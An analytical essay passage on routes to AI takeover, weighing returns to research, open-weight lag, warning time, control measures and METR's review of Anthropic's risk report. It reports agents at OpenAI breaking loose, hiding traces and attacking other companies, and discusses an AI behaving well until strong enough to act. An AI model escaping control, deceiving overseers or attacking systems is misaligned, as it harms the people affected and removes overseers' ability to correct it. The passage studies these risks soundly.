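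But handing work to AI becomes a takeover only if people can no longer take it back. A company that uses AI accountants has not lost control to them if it can still replace them with people. People could become unable to take work back if they lost the skills to do it, or if doing so put them at too great a competitive disadvantage. A company that went back to human staff would have higher costs than its rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind its neighbours. Companies or countries could still go back together, through laws or treaties, as long as voters and governments kept enough power to make and enforce them.

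The least certain part of the argument is whether people would lose that power. Oil provides a partial comparison, because a government funded by oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 after following countries over long periods. Control could also pass to the few people who own the AI, which would be a disaster for everyone else but not an AI takeover.

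The handover depends on adoption, so the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are a better defence against it than diminishing returns are. If institutions take decades to change, people have time to notice what they are losing, but reversing the change may also take decades.

### How long a lead lasts

A system that improves faster than its rivals gains a decisive advantage only if they cannot catch up in time, which depends as much on how far behind they are as on how fast it improves. Bostrom argued that if the rise to superintelligence took days or weeks, one project would probably finish before any other began, but that several would advance together if it took decades.

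Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a public measure of that distance. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major open-weight model to the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. For Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days.

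Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's time horizons and cites an average of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla also found that open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. At those rates the gap would close in about 11 months. But Kinniment and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months at the frontier, so open models may not be catching up.

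All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a company's real lead over the public could be longer. Its lead over the nearest closed competitor is probably shorter, since OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other within the past two years.

The value of a 93-day lead depends on the returns to research. Suppose a rival follows the leader's exact path 93 days behind, in the growth model with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of software efficiency that takes a year. The leader starts out roughly 20% more efficient. After ten doublings, its advantage is about threefold if r is 2, still about 20% if r is 1, and only 5% if r is 0.75. Even the threefold advantage may not be decisive, because a rival with three times as many chips could match the leader's output. With r at 2, the advantage would exceed tenfold after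 about five more doublings.

The same lag can be expressed in task length. The table also shows how long AI would take to progress from tasks that occupy a person for a working week (40 hours) to tasks that occupy a person for a working year (2,000 hours):

| Pace of progress | Doubling time of the time horizon | Leader's advantage in task length from a 93-day lag | Time from week-long to year-long tasks |
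|---|---|---|---|
| Half the current estimate | 7.2 months | 1.3 times | 3.4 years |
| Current estimate | 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 20 months |
| Ten times the current estimate | 11 days | About 360 times | 2 months |

If progress slows, a three-month lead gives little advantage, and the leader would face defenders with AI almost as good as its own. The computer scientist Yann LeCun relies on this in an argument that *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) extracted from podcast interviews. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. He also expects people to have AI assistants that are at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them and that would block its messages like a spam filter.

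Karnofsky doubts that such a balance of power would help if the defenders' own systems were willing to cooperate with the attackers against people.

Small leads also mean that dangerous abilities spread quickly. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model still scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor ("Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills", The Next Web, October 2026). A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and users can train the safeguards away.

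If defenders get a new hacking ability 93 days before everyone else, they have that long to find flaws, write patches and install them. The median patch takes 43 days to install, which leaves 50 days to find the flaw and write the patch, and less than that for half of all patches. Slower progress at the frontier would lengthen the 93 days only if open-weight models also took longer to catch up. But it would make each new ability a smaller advance on the last, so defenders would have less to fix each time.

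### How much warning people would get

Slower progress would give people more time to learn from early failures. Suppose AI systems begin to misbehave in obvious ways when they can do week-long tasks, and a takeover requires year-long projects. Nobody knows whether these lengths are right, but if they are, the warning time would range from more than three years at half the current pace to two months at ten times the current pace, as shown in the last column of the table.

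The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that warnings come early. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) notes that the behaviour of OpenAI's agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce, even though the harm was small. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that both OpenAI and Anthropic then reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

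Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They now consider it plausible that AI will give attackers an advantage over defenders.

The warnings also took time to reach the public. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and attacked other companies in July, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July. The full extent became clear only in August. A delay of two to three months matters little if the dangerous period lasts years. At ten times the current pace, the whole period in the table would be over before the public heard of the first incident.

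Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. In his comparison with civil wars, rebels avoid attacks that are bound to fail and then move quickly when they see a chance to win. An AI system that could judge its own chances might behave well until it was strong enough. Slower progress would then give researchers more time to study the system, but not necessarily any incidents to learn from.

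Whether early failures help also depends on whether people can recover from them. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures after each problem, as they have with earlier technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. Koçak and colleagues compare the two and find that they agree about the current state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether people could recover from failures and how fast capability will arrive. Evidence about returns to research bears directly on the question of speed.

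Institutions' checks would have to keep pace with AI progress. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They think the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They also suggest agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Laboratories can measure these things best, but they have reason not to publish figures that might help their competitors or attract regulation.

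### Which routes survive under each combination of returns

The returns to research and the returns to intelligence could each turn out to be strong or weak. The table shows which routes would remain open, assuming that AI reaches roughly human ability in most kinds of work:

| | Intelligence beyond the human level brings much more power | Intelligence beyond the human level brings little more power |
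|---|---|---|
| **AI research speeds itself up (r above 1)** | A single dominant system, many copies and gradual handover | Many copies and gradual handover |
| **The feedback fades (r below 1)** | Many copies and gradual handover; a single system only if its rivals cannot keep up for other reasons | Gradual handover; many copies if chips become plentiful enough |

If both returns are strong, one system could gain a decisive lead with little warning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear this situation most, and it is the only one in which an intelligence explosion alone could produce a takeover.

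If AI research speeds itself up but extra intelligence brings little power, the research would still make AI more efficient to run. Ten doublings of software efficiency would turn the 50 million copies in the earlier example into about 50 billion on the same chips. Each copy might be no better at politics than a capable person, but together they would outnumber humanity about six to one. A sceptic who relies only on Hanania's argument about intelligence still has to explain why the number of copies would not make up for the limited power of each one.

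If intelligence brings power but the feedback from AI improving AI weakens, AI could still become superhuman through ordinary growth in chips and software. Several developers would probably reach that point within months of each other, so a single system could dominate only if something else held its rivals back, such as a government seizing most of the world's chips. People might face many superhuman systems that had spread through the economy over several years. People would have had more time to test these systems but would also have come to depend on them.

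If both returns are weak, takeover by a single system would no longer be feasible. The number of copies would then depend mainly on how many chips people build, and governments can observe and restrict chip production more easily than software. Gradual handover would remain possible because it requires only that AI work be cheap and good enough.

Diminishing returns would block all three routes only if AI stopped improving well short of human ability in important kinds of work. People would then keep the jobs AI could not do, which would preserve some of their bargaining power. The claim that AI will plateau this early is much stronger than the claim that returns are diminishing. Progress in 2026 is stronger evidence against such a plateau in mathematics and programming than in laboratory work or long-term judgment.

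The columns also simplify, because intelligence may bring a lot of power in one field and little in another. An AI might break a new signature scheme for $100,000 and still be unable to win an army's loyalty. An AI relying on many copies would then focus on the fields where skill helps most, such as hacking and finance, and use money or stolen access to gain what it could not get by persuasion.

### Safety that depends on limited capability

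In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

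METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

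This judgment gives some support to people who doubt that AI can take over today, but none to the claim that AI will remain unable to do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

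Evaluators already struggle to measure the models' limits. In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR had too few sufficiently hard tasks to base this conclusion on the tests alone, so it also used general evidence about the model.

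If the length of the longest tasks that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it would have grown by a factor of about two and a half between mid-July and early December. METR's judgment about the July models may therefore not apply to the models that laboratories now use internally.

If AI systems become capable enough to take over, developers will need other grounds for saying that the risk is low. One is evidence that a system does not have the goal of taking over, but Cotra writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring this, and that it is hard to confidently bound the risk even for the coming months. Another is control, meaning measures such as monitoring and isolation that prevent harm even if a system attempts it. Kapoor and Narayanan think that extra money would achieve more in control than in alignment. They say that known control methods would have prevented the attack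 on Hugging Face, but that companies need to invest in better ones because the known methods will stop working as agents improve.

A developer could also stop or slow down when it can no longer show that its models are safe. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety legislation, criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Strongly diminishing returns would make such a pause less damaging to a company, because its competitors would gain less ground while it waited. If AI research speeds itself up, a company could lose its lead by pausing for three months, so it would face the most pressure to continue when a pause was most important.
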